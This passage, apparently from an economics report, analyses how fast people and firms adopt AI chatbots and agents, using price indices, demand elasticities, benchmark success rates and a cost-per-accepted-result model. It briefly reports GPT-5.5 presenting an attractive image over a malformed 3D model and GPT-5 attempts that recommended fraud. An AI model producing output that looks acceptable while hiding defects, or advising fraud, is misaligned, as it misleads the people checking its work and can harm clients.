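The comparison also mixes different kinds of adoption. A household had to spend a lot of money on its first PC, and the usual figures count homes that owned one. The AI figures count individuals who used a program on a device they already had. Appel and colleagues cite this existing infrastructure as one reason AI spread so quickly, along with the ease of typing or speaking a request. The device and the internet connection were the expensive parts of the system, and the chatbot itself was free, so people had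 no reason to wait for a lower price.

### What counts as a user

Accurate surveys of AI use can give very different results because they measure different things. Suppose that out of 100 adults, 60 have tried a chatbot, 35 used one in the past week, and 15 of those 35 use one on most days. Depending on the question asked, a survey could find that 60%, 35% or 15% of adults use chatbots. If the 15 frequent users each spend three hours a week on chatbots and the other 20 weekly users each spend 15 minutes, the total is 50 hours a week. That is half an hour per adult, or a little over 1% of a 40-hour week.

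The share of people who have ever used a chatbot can hardly fall, and it stops being informative once most people have tried one. If the 15 frequent users in the example doubled their time, total hours would rise by 90%, but all three percentages would stay the same. Phone dictation had the same gap between trying a product and using it regularly.

Surveys also differ in whom they ask and what they ask about. Appel and colleagues cite a Gallup poll in which 40% of American employees said in 2025 that they used AI at work, up from 20% in 2023. The similar figure of nearly 40% from late 2024 covers all working-age adults, including those without jobs, and counts use at home. Respondents may also disagree about whether reading an AI summary above their search results counts as using AI.

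More recent evidence suggests that more people are using AI, and using it more often. Stewart (2026) reported in October in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that near-daily use had more than doubled. Frequency of use matters more for forecasting effects on work than the share of people who have ever tried a chatbot.

### What changed in late 2022

Someone watching the price of language models would have had little warning of ChatGPT. In the autumn of 2022, OpenAI already sold developers access to models closely related to the one behind ChatGPT. Its best text model cost about two cents per thousand tokens, which are pieces of text averaging about three quarters of a word. A 300-word answer therefore cost less than a cent, and 50 such answers a month would have cost less than 50 cents. Making the answers free removed the need to enter card details, which may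 have mattered, but probably few people were waiting for the price to fall.

Quality is a better candidate, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to follow instructions and hold a conversation, but its general ability was low by later standards. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses an index of test scores on which a GPT-3.5 model from the same generation as the first ChatGPT scored 0.08, GPT-4 scored 0.24, and the best model of December 2025 scored more than 0.7. Mass use began at the bottom of this range, so the quality threshold for many early uses must have been low. As with free web translation, a rough answer was enough for people who would otherwise have had none.

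The largest change was probably in ease of use. Suppose a chatbot saves ten minutes on each letter for someone whose time is worth $30 an hour, a saving of $5 per letter. If the developers' version takes three hours to learn, the user must write 18 letters to make up for that time. If a website takes one minute to learn, the first letter more than makes up for it. In the threshold model, the website reduced the full cost from about $90 to 50 cents, while the price of the model's answers changed by a cent.

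Publicity increased at the same time, because a free website is easy to show to a friend or a journalist. Under the Bass model, this would account for much of the growth. Adoption figures alone cannot separate the effect of ease of use from that of awareness, since both improved in the same week in nearly every country. The argument for ease of use is that neither price nor quality explains the growth, because answers were already cheap and models of similar ability had been available for months without attracting the public.

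A forecaster would therefore have needed to predict a product launch, which can't be done from price trends. OpenAI itself called ChatGPT a research preview. Price also can't explain the later growth in use, because ChatGPT stayed free while the share of employees using AI at work doubled between 2023 and 2025.

### The price of a given performance

Prices matter to the companies that run chatbots and to developers who build on their models. A company can afford to give away a better model when that model becomes cheaper to run. The best-known measure of how fast these costs are falling comes from Epoch AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, or about 47% a quarter.

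To estimate how quickly the price of a given level of quality falls, a researcher chooses a benchmark and a score, such as 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. Each model's cost per question is the number of tokens it reads and writes, multiplied by their prices. The researcher finds the lowest cost of reaching the score at each date and measures its rate of decline. Roodman (2026) did this in *The plunging price of thought* for five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, with data since 2023.

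In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could reach 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 0.04 cents, about 725 times less. This was a much faster fall than is typical. If the cost had fallen 13-fold a year, it would have dropped about 47-fold in 18 months, to just over half a cent.

One reason for the difference is that the cost of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost initially falls 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, and two years later falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. The rate also depends on the test, with costs falling 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. A forecast of when a task will become affordable should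 therefore account for how long ago a model first managed it.

Other researchers get very different results because they measure different prices. The table shows what a $1 price would fall to after a year.

| Source | Price measured | $1 after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's earlier estimate | Cheapest model, per token, at a given score | 0.1–11 cents |
| Demirer and colleagues | Cheapest model as good as GPT-4, per token | About 3 cents |
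| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a given score, per question | 8 cents |
| *The Price of Progress* | Given benchmark performance | 10–20 cents |
| Zhu | All models on sale, per token, adjusted for capability | 60 cents |
| Zhu | The same models from month to month, per token | 93 cents |
| Demirer and colleagues | Average paid per token in 2025 | About $1 |

Epoch AI earlier found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year across six benchmarks, with the fastest falls being the most recent. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found falls of 5- to 10-fold a year. In the journal version of their market study, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis (2026) again report that the price of a given level of intelligence has dropped about a thousandfold.

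The slower estimates come from Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, who wanted an index like those that statistical agencies use for computers. He joined 21,024 posted prices to a single capability score for each model, which he estimated from benchmark results. He then fitted

log p = α + β·θ + δ

where p is a model's price per token, θ is its capability, α is a constant and δ is an effect for each month. The change in δ shows how the price of equal capability moves over time. From January 2025 to July 2026 it fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

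The average posted price rose by about 7% a year over those months. Capability became cheaper because better models arrived at similar prices, and half of the total fall came in two months, February and September 2025. An index that follows each model's own price therefore shows almost no fall. Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern among closed-source models, whose developers keep them private. The prices of these models changed in only 1.8% of weeks, and new versions often started at the old version's price.

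Zhu's rate depends heavily on the benchmarks. Six of the ten that link older and newer models showed signs that some models might have seen the questions during training. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it lowered the estimated annual fall from 40% to 29%, or from 59% to 32% with another treatment of measurement error. A threshold forecast also depends on the benchmarks, because the forecaster has to know how far a model is from the required quality, and a ranking can't show that.

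Zhu's results do not refute Epoch AI's, because he measured prices across the whole market and Epoch AI measured only the lowest prices. His minimum price for models above the January 2025 median capability fell 37% a year, still far less than Epoch AI's 13-fold, but this was the price of tokens rather than of answers, which Epoch AI measured. He also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish any fall, but his data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, too few to test its estimate.

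### What the 13-fold figure leaves out

Price estimates per token don't account for the length of answers. If the price per token falls to a fifth but a reasoning model writes ten times as many tokens, the answer costs twice as much. Roodman and Bye avoid this problem for their test questions by pricing the whole answer, but their estimate wrongly assumes that users keep asking for the same performance.

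Demirer and colleagues collected price and usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. In 2025, the average price its customers paid stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Over the year, the score of the model behind the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44, so customers got better answers at about the same price per token. *The Price of Progress* found, however, that running the best models costs 3 to 18 times more each year, because they are bigger and reason for longer.

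Benchmarks may also overstate the quality of cheap models. Many small models learn from the outputs of larger ones, a method called distillation. In an essay on the cost of running models, Epoch AI warned that such models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem to be more brittle overall, so part of the measured fall in price might be an artefact. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr raised another difficulty, that AI companies use investors' money to sell at a loss. Users do pay these subsidised prices, but the prices could rise again if investors stop covering the losses.

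None of these estimates includes the time people spend checking answers, which is nearly the whole cost for an ordinary chatbot user. At $30 an hour, two minutes of checking costs $1, while the answer costs a fraction of a cent.

### How use responds to price

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. When the price falls, spending rises if the elasticity is above one and falls if it is below one. For example, if the price halves, use rises by 46% and spending falls by 27% at an elasticity of 0.55, whereas use rises by 116% and spending rises by 8% at an elasticity of 1.11.

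Demirer and colleagues estimated those two numbers from 32,539 daily observations of how many tokens each company on OpenRouter processed for each open-source model. Because many companies run the same model at different prices, the researchers could separate the effect of price from that of quality.

| What the estimate compares | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| All models on the same day | 0.55 |
| Companies running the same model, over time | 1.08 |
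| The same, allowing for each company's own appeal and daily changes in each model's popularity | 1.11 |

The first estimate is too low because better models tend to cost more and also attract more use. The third is the most credible, but its standard error of 0.22 gives a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 1.5. Halving the price could therefore do anything from cutting spending by 20% to raising it by 45%.

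Even if that estimate were precise, it would measure the response to one company's price cut, while a forecaster needs the response to a general fall in prices. The general response must be smaller, because a company that cuts its price for a model takes customers from others that run the same model, and total use may barely change. For this reason, Demirer and colleagues see little short-run evidence for the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency increases total consumption of a resource so much that spending on it rises. Some of the measured response also comes from OpenRouter's software, which can choose a cheap provider for users.

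Their figures come from day-to-day changes, but firms may take months to decide whether to build on a model. Total use has grown enormously. OpenRouter alone processed more than 100 trillion tokens in 2025, and the Atlanta Fed (2026) found that American firms expected to raise their yearly AI spending from $1,358 to $2,068 per employee. Rising spending while unit prices fall is consistent with a long-run elasticity above one. But models were also getting better and more firms were hearing about them, so the elasticity can't be inferred from the growth alone.

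When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor on OpenRouter fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model released the same month, seemed to add to total use without displacing its rivals. This fits the idea that low prices bring in work that nobody would otherwise have done with AI. But a single large app joining OpenRouter that week could have had the same effect, and most releases caused no visible change in the total.

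Customers differ widely in what they will pay. On OpenRouter in late 2025, they paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for work on search engine rankings and 17 cents for translation. They used the most capable models for programming and the least capable for translation. Open-source models cost about 87% less than closed ones with the same test scores, but they handled only a quarter of tokens in December 2025. Either the tests don't measure something that customers value, or customers distrust the cheaper models.

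Appel and colleagues found weak price sensitivity among businesses that build on Claude, since their most common tasks also tended to be the more expensive ones. But they compared different tasks rather than the same task at different prices. Businesses may use AI most where it is worth the most, and a price cut might still lead them to use it for many smaller tasks. OpenRouter's users are mostly app developers and Anthropic's business customers are early adopters, so neither group is a good guide to the public, whose bills don't change when tokens get cheaper.

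### Unequal use at a price of zero

Free access has not led to equal use across countries. Appel and colleagues analysed a million conversations on Claude's free and Pro versions and calculated a usage index for each country. The index is the country's share of Claude use divided by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means the two shares are equal.

| Country | Usage index, August 2025 |
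|---|---|
| Israel | 7.0 |
| Singapore | 4.57 |
| Australia | 4.10 |
| South Korea | 3.73 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 |
| India | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 0.2 |

The index rises strongly with income. Use per working-age person was about 17 times higher in Singapore than in India. The index counts conversations, so it doesn't show whether Singapore has more users or more active ones.

The effect of income on adoption is hard to explain when using a chatbot takes only the user's own time. Suppose a question takes three minutes to write and check and saves ten minutes of work. Someone who earns $40 an hour gains $4.67 and someone who earns $2 an hour gains 23 cents, but both gain seven minutes. A lower wage reduces the value of the time spent and the time saved in the same proportion, so both people should adopt.

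Income must therefore matter in other ways. A phone, a data plan or a Claude subscription takes up a larger share of a low income. Poorer countries have fewer desk jobs, where a chatbot saves the most time, and chatbots may work less well in local languages. The index covers only Claude, so a country where people prefer ChatGPT will score low even if they use chatbots heavily.

Income doesn't fully explain differences in use even within the United States. Washington, DC, had the highest use relative to its population, at 3.82, and Utah was close behind at 3.78, ahead of California. Use also reflected local jobs, with more computing tasks in California and more financial ones in Florida.

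Data on how people use Claude give some support to the threshold model. Programming makes up more than half of use in India but about a third worldwide, and countries with high use per person have a wider mix of uses, with more education, science and business. This pattern would be expected if programmers gain the most from chatbots and adopt them first. However, the data compare countries at one moment, while the model predicts change over time. If the model is right, programming's share of use in India should fall as more Indians adopt chatbots.

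## AI agents that do paid work

Unlike a chatbot, which only answers questions, an AI agent uses a language model to carry out a whole task, such as preparing a price quotation or editing a video, by opening files, running software and revising its own drafts. Firms can give agents work they would otherwise pay a person to do. Comparing the price of one run with the person's fee can make the agent look cheaper than it is, because a client pays for work that is good enough to use, and an agent may need several attempts to produce it.

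### The cost per accepted result

Let r be the cost of running the agent once, c the cost of checking its output, and s the chance that the output is good enough. If attempts are independent and the firm keeps trying until one succeeds, it needs 1/s attempts on average. The cost per accepted result is therefore

(r + c) / s + K/N

K is the yearly cost of fitting the agent into the work, including connecting it to the firm's files, writing instructions and training staff. N is the number of results the firm needs each year.

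Suppose a firm pays a person $100 for a short market report. An agent can produce one for $4, and checking it takes 15 minutes from someone paid $50 an hour, which adds $12.50. If 40% of the agent's reports are good enough, each accepted report costs an average of $16.50/0.4, or $41.25, excluding the cost of fitting the agent to the task.

| Change | Cost per accepted report | Saving |
|---|---|---|
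| None | $41.25 | – |
| Runs cost a tenth as much | $32.25 | 22% |
| Checking takes half as long | $25.63 | 38% |
| Success rate doubles to 80% | $20.63 | 50% |

The price of a given level of performance is falling rapidly, but this can't make the agent much cheaper to use because checking is three quarters of the cost of each attempt. Even if runs were free, an accepted report would cost $31.25.

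The cost of fitting can matter more. If fitting costs $200,000 and lasts four years, and the interest rate is 10%, the formula used for the reaper gives a yearly cost of $60,000. For a firm that needs 2,000 reports a year, this adds $30 to the cost of each report, bringing it to $71.25. A firm that needs fewer than about 1,000 reports a year is better off if it keeps paying a person.

Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. An agent may fail because the task involves software it can't operate, and then trying again won't help. In the extreme case, the agent always succeeds on 40% of the reports and always fails on the rest. The firm should then run it once and give the failures to a person, at an average cost of $16.50 + 0.6 × $100, or $76.50. Adding $30 for fitting makes the agent more expensive than the person. Before the cost of fitting, the break-even success rate is (r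 + c) divided by the person's fee, or 16.5% here, whether attempts are independent or failures always repeat. But the savings above that rate are much smaller when failures repeat.

### Agents and experts on the same work

OpenAI researchers Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) made this calculation with real data in *GDPval*. They asked professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to write tasks typical of their work. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the expert's work with a model's without knowing which was which. An average task took the expert 404 minutes, worth $361 at median wages. Reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes, worth $86.

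| Model | Rated better than the expert | Cost of one run | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 7 cents | About $680 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 29 cents | About $300 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 75 cents | About $250 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 76 cents | About $220 |

GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than an expert, counting only the cost of running it. With checking and repeated attempts included, it was 1.63 times cheaper. If the expert tried it once and then did the failed tasks by hand, it was only 1.18 times cheaper. GPT-4o cost a tenth as much to run as GPT-5, but using it cost almost twice as much as paying the expert. Unless checking became faster, even a model that never failed would cost $86 per result, about a quarter of the expert's cost.

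The model's work counted as a success only if it was better than an experienced professional's. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the human version. A customer who would accept such work faces a lower cost, like the customers who accepted imperfect translations. The calculation also assumes that nobody needs to check the expert's work.

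Other simplifications favour the models. The tasks came with full instructions and all the necessary files, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length. In an office, someone has to write those instructions, and half an hour of writing would add about $27 to the cost of each result at the wages in the study.

Success rates have since risen. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026, experts rated GPT-5.2 Pro's work better than the human version on 60% of tasks and equal on another 14%. If checking still cost $86 and only work rated better than the human version were accepted, an accepted result would cost at least $143.

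*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found larger savings, but did not count the cost of checking the agents' work. Its agents took 88% less time than people on tasks that both completed successfully. A run cost an average of $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, which was 96% and 90% less than the human workers cost. Those percentages imply that a person cost about $25 per task. Ten minutes of checking at $50 an hour would cost $8.33, several times the cost of a run.

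When a computer can check the work, r matters much more. *Vero* (2026) tested agents on formally verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that a program can check. GPT-5.5, on a very high effort setting, spent the most in total but had the lowest cost per completed project, at $106 against $182 to $464 for the other agents. Its median failed run cost $53 and its median successful run $43, because agents that got stuck kept spending. Estimating r only from successful runs therefore makes the agent look too cheap. The ranking also changes if the customer pays for each requirement proved instead of each finished project, because the two weakest agents were the cheapest by that measure.

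### The Remote Labor Index

The best-known test of agents on complete commissions is the *Remote Labor Index*. For the first version, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers, had already completed, including building plans, product animations, games and data analysis. An agent received the client's brief and files, and three evaluators decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The projects had taken people an average of 29 hours and cost an average of $633, with a median cost of $200.

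| Date | Best agent | Projects completed to the freelancer's standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The rise comes partly from better models and partly from more generous test conditions. In the first tests, the average run cost $2.34 and none cost more than $30. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the July tests allowed up to 24 hours and $50 for each project, or $150 for Fable 5. Agents could use more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised the first one's work until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. But the models were also clearly improving. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for the new model, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 20.8% for OpenAI's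 GPT-6 Astra.

In October 2025 agents were close to the point where a client might as well not try them. An evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, which costs $5.70 at $30 an hour, so one attempt cost about $8 in total. Manus's successful projects were worth $1,720 altogether, or about $7 for each project attempted. (Dividing $8 by the 2.5% success rate gives about $320 per accepted project, half the average fee, but that would be true only if Manus could eventually complete any project by trying again.)

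By November 2026 an agent was worth trying on many more projects. If a run costs $50 and checking takes no longer than before, a 41.3% success rate makes an attempt worthwhile on any project with a fee above about $135. If the run costs $150, the minimum fee is about $380, well above the median. The cost of a run is therefore a large part of the total for such long projects, unlike in the market report example. This cost does not always fall when a better model comes out. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task on its tests, against $3.14 for Fable 5. The new model produced about 1.7 times as much text, which outweighed a price cut on text it had already read.

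The Center for AI Safety also found that success rates were no lower on projects that took people longer. An agent therefore saves the most on long, expensive projects, provided they don't take much longer to check. Mazeika and colleagues expected checking to take longer as agents improved, because early failures were often obvious, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

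The index covers only 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, the freelance platform from which most of the projects came, so it does not estimate the share of all remote work that AI could do. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to clients or working in a team, and work whose results take months to judge. They also left out most writing, because AI could already do much of it.

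### Failures that checking misses

So far, the calculation has assumed that checkers catch every failure. Suppose instead that the firm in the market report example misses one bad report in ten. It now accepts 46% of the agent's reports and spends $35.87 per accepted report, less than it would with perfect checking, but 13% of the accepted reports are bad. If each bad one costs $1,000 to fix, the total cost is $166 per accepted report, far more than the person's fee. With a success rate of 80%, only 2.4% of the accepted reports would be bad, and the total cost would be about $45. A higher success rate therefore reduces both the number of attempts needed and the damage from missed failures.

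The Center for AI Safety had this problem when it tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on earlier AI models, then used it on new ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. At least 65% of the projects the judge accepted were therefore not good enough, even though it may have accepted only about one in eight of the inadequate projects. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model.

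Some failures also do much more harm than others. In GDPval, experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing attempts as catastrophic, meaning they would have caused serious harm in real use, such as through a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. Patwardhan and colleagues did not include the cost of such mistakes in their comparison.

A firm can save on checking if it knows which outputs are likely to be wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) tested this on 750 questions about hospital patients' records, such as whether someone's kidneys had failed after a scan. Each agent gave its confidence in its answer, which the researchers used to decide which answers a clinician should review. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. Reaching 76% reliability would require clinicians to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. At $12.50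 per review, that costs $4.90 per question for GPT-5.4 and $3.70 for Sonnet 5, a difference that a ranking by accuracy would not show.

The person who checks AI output may also have less to lose than the employer. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a case in which the chance of catching an error depends on the effort spent checking, and the worker and the institution lose different amounts from a failure. An employee who risks criticism will probably check less carefully than an employer who risks a lawsuit would like. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling while the cost of verifying it is rising, so firms will be tempted to use unchecked output. Some translation customers have already used it.

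### Why software came first

Software development was the first profession to use agents heavily. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites a Forbes report that Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

The cost rule gives several reasons for this. The agent competes with programmers' high fees. Automated tests catch many errors at almost no cost, which lowers c and lets the agent try again without a person's help. Programmers keep a history of every change and can reverse a bad one, so a missed failure usually costs less than it would in a published report or a legal filing. The cost of fitting is also low, because the agent works on files that are already on the programmer's computer.

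Other explanations fit equally well. Programmers tend to hear about AI tools early and can install them without help, so an imitation model would also predict that they adopt first. AI companies have trained their models heavily on code, which raises s. Brand and Burnham expect other office work to change similarly, with people spending less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

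### How many firms use AI

Official surveys of AI adoption usually count the firms that use it. Appel and colleagues cite a US Census Bureau survey in which 9.7% of firms used AI to produce goods or services in August 2025, up from 3.7% two years earlier. In the information sector, about one firm in four used it, roughly ten times the rate in hotels and restaurants. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that adoption by organisations continued to rise.

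The Census figure and the Gallup poll mentioned earlier, in which 40% of American employees used AI at work in 2025, could both be right, because most firms are small and most AI users may work for large ones. Suppose that 90 firms have ten employees each and ten firms have 400 each. If nine of the small firms and six of the large ones use AI, 15% of firms use it, but those firms employ 51% of the workers. The Brookings survey mentioned earlier showed the same pattern on a smaller scale.

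The questions also differ, and a firm whose staff use chatbots to write emails might truthfully answer that it doesn't use AI to produce goods or services. Managers may also not know what their staff use. Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, point out that these tools need little special equipment, so they can spread inside a firm without any decision by management. Payment records are inaccurate in other ways, since they count a firm as a user if one employee has a paid subscription but miss a firm whose staff all use free versions.

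None of these figures measures how much work AI does, but spending gives a rough idea. American firms in the Atlanta Fed's survey expected to spend $2,068 a year per employee. That is about $9 per working day, enough to pay for two runs a day of the agent in the market report example. The average probably hides large differences, with programmers using AI heavily and other employees using it very little.

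Light use may also last. In Koren and colleagues' model, supervising an AI tool takes time that workers could spend doing the job themselves. Workers start using the tool when its output is worth more than that time, and hand over the whole job only when the tool becomes much more capable. Between those two thresholds, they do best using it for part of the work. Many workers may be close to the first threshold at the same time, so a small improvement can bring in many new users without changing how most of them spend their day.

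### Why a firm may wait

As with the invoice machine, a firm that would already gain from an agent may still do better to wait, because it can't recover the fitting cost. The price of runs isn't a reason to wait, since the firm pays for them as it goes.

Suppose the firm needs 2,000 market reports a year. An agent would save it $117,500 a year, before the $200,000 cost of fitting. The firm expects fitting to cost $160,000 next year, and thinks that if it adopts now, there is an even chance it would have to redo the work then for a new generation of agents. Waiting a year would save it $20,000 in interest, $40,000 from the lower cost of fitting and, on average, $80,000 from not having to do the work twice. That total of $140,000 is more than the $117,500 it would lose, so it should wait. A firm that needs 3,000 reports would lose $176,250 by waiting and should start now. Firms that need between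 about 1,000 and 2,400 reports a year have therefore crossed their cost threshold but are right to wait.

*Technology Adoption with Uncertain Future Costs and Quality* (Smith and Ulu, 2012) compares three ways of deciding whether to buy a new technology. The simplest is to buy if the lifetime gain exceeds the cost. A more careful buyer also considers buying later, and a third can buy now and upgrade later. The paper's numerical example could describe a firm that is planning for three years and whose present method is worth $100,000 a year. A tool costing $300,000 today would be worth $280,000 a year. A free version next year will be worth $200,000 a year, and another free version the year after will be worth $300,000 a year.

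If the firm can switch only once, it should buy now, which brings $540,000 over the three years, compared with $500,000 for waiting. If it can switch every year, it should wait and take both free versions, which brings $600,000, compared with $560,000 for buying now. The ability to upgrade makes the firm better off but also leads it to delay. Smith and Ulu show that, for the same reason, an improvement in the technology can sometimes discourage people from adopting it now.

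When future progress is uncertain, the standard option-value rule sets a higher bar for adoption. Without the option to wait, a firm should invest when the present value of its gains, V, exceeds the fitting cost, I. With it, the firm should invest only when

V ≥ I × β / (β − 1)

where β is the solution greater than 1 to ½σ²β(β − 1) + μβ − i = 0. Here i is the interest rate, μ is the expected yearly growth of the gains and σ is the uncertainty of that growth. At 10% interest and 2.5% growth, V has to be 1.5 times the cost if σ is 10%, and 2.4 times the cost if σ is 30%. The formula only works if gains grow more slowly than the interest rate. AI agents have recently improved much faster than that, and if firms expected this to continue forever, the rule would tell them never to adopt.

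### Pilot early, commit late

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI now, wait, or run a small pilot that saves no money at first but teaches the firm how to use agents. In the next period, the firm sees how good AI has become, and if it piloted or waited, it can then deploy or walk away. A firm that deployed at the start benefits from only part of the improvement, because its system was built around the older model.

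In the table, full deployment costs 2 units, a pilot costs 0.12 and the firm expects AI to improve by 80%.

| Share of the improvement that an early system captures | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |

If the early system would capture little of the improvement, the pilot is the best choice. If the firm can easily replace the model inside its system, it should deploy now. Greater uncertainty about progress makes piloting and waiting more valuable, because the firm can decide not to deploy if progress is less than expected.

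The case for pilots depends heavily on how much firms learn from them. Tewari assumes that a pilot costs 6% as much as a full deployment but that the firm learns twice as much from it. If the firm learned the same amount from both, the same formula would value the pilot at −0.045, and waiting would be the best choice in the first row. Tewari, who works for an investment firm that specialises in AI, calls the numbers illustrative. The model also leaves out competitors, who could win customers while the firm waits.

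### The cost of reorganising work

Much of the fitting cost comes from changing how people work. In the market report example, writers spent two hours on each report, or 4,000 hours a year for 2,000 reports. With the agent, the firm needs about 5,000 attempts and 1,250 hours of checking. It has to turn writers into reviewers, decide who is responsible for mistakes, and either find other work for the remaining 2,750 hours or cut jobs. Until it does, it pays for both the agent and the writers.

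The history of electricity suggests that the gains from a new technology can take a long time to arrive. In a 1990 essay, David explained why American factories gained little at first from electric motors. Owners tended to replace the steam engine with one large motor and keep the shafts and belts that drove all the machines. The large gains came later, when they rebuilt factories around small motors for individual machines. Patwardhan and colleagues cite this history as a reason to measure directly what AI can do, since adoption figures may lag by years.

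There is little evidence on what it costs firms to reorganise work for AI agents. Agents need less engineering than custom computer vision systems, and some improvements are cheap. In GDPval, instructions telling GPT-5 to inspect its finished files raised the share of runs in which it did so from 15% to 97%, and its success rate by five percentage points. If that rate rose from 39% to 44%, the cost per accepted result would fall by about 11%. A firm could write such instructions once and use them for every task of the same kind. Deciding which tasks to give to agents, preparing data and handling exceptions take longer, and each firm has to do them for itself.

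### Did the order and date follow the cost rule?

The cost rule predicts fairly well who adopts AI first. It predicts early adoption where work is expensive, quick to check and done in large volumes, which fits software and the early use of AI by large firms. It also fits the freelance projects that agents completed in 2025, which included sound editing, logos and charts. A client can judge these in a few minutes, whereas checking a building design takes professional software and some expertise. However, agents were also worse at building designs, so this pattern doesn't show how much the cost of checking mattered.

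The success rate alone would give a different order of adoption. In GDPval, the best models came closest to matching experts in government, retail and wholesale work, but none of these led the adoption of agents. Rules can also change the order, as they did for radiologists and translators of court documents.

The date of adoption is harder to forecast. According to the GDPval calculation, AI became cheaper than an expert for the average professional task in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. If firms had adopted AI as soon as it crossed that threshold, it would have been common in offices by the summer. But in August, fewer than one in ten American firms used it to produce goods or services. The calculation left out the cost of fitting AI into a firm's work, the time needed to write instructions, failures that go unnoticed, and the value of waiting, all of which delay adoption.

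A forecaster who included all of these would still have needed to predict the success rate. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 4.2% in February 2026. At that growth rate it would have reached about 13% by November, but the actual score was 41.3%. Using that forecast and a price of $50 a run, a forecaster would have expected agents to be worth trying only on projects with fees above about $420, but the actual threshold was $135.

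## From adoption to effects on society

A labour ministry predicting unemployment, or a security agency predicting attacks, needs to know more than when agents will undercut freelancers. It also has to estimate how many users the effect requires and how long they will take to act. Unemployment would rise only after many firms had changed how they work, whereas one person with a capable system could carry out an attack.

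### Three stages

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, separate three stages that forecasters often confuse. Capability existence is the first time a system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment begins when widely used products or workflows include that ability. Societal transformation begins when the ability measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale.

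Their review for the research organisation RAND is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, but its stages apply equally to a program that reads invoices. Its "capability existence" stage is the same as capability arrival. Its "deployment" stage covers both the crossing of the price and quality thresholds and adoption, which can be many years apart.

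Computer scientists usually forecast when AI will be able to do a task, and economists when it will affect society. A computer scientist can therefore predict AGI by 2030 and an economist no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both may be right. Suppose a programmer and an economist agree that software will match a trained accounts clerk in 2030, that it will be good and cheap enough for the median firm in 2032, that half of firms will use it by 2037, and that the number of clerks will visibly fall by 2040. If asked when AI will "do" invoices, the programmer would say 2030 and the economist 2040.

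A reader can also mistake matching dates for agreement. Another economist might also answer 2040, but expect the capability to arrive in 2036 and the lags to be much shorter. This economist expects four years of warning after the capability arrives, compared with the first economist's ten.

A gap between two forecast dates does not always reflect an expected lag. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. But rewording a question about the same milestone could move the answers by ten to fifteen years. The median for full automation was also 48 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, which suggests that respondents had no firm view of it.

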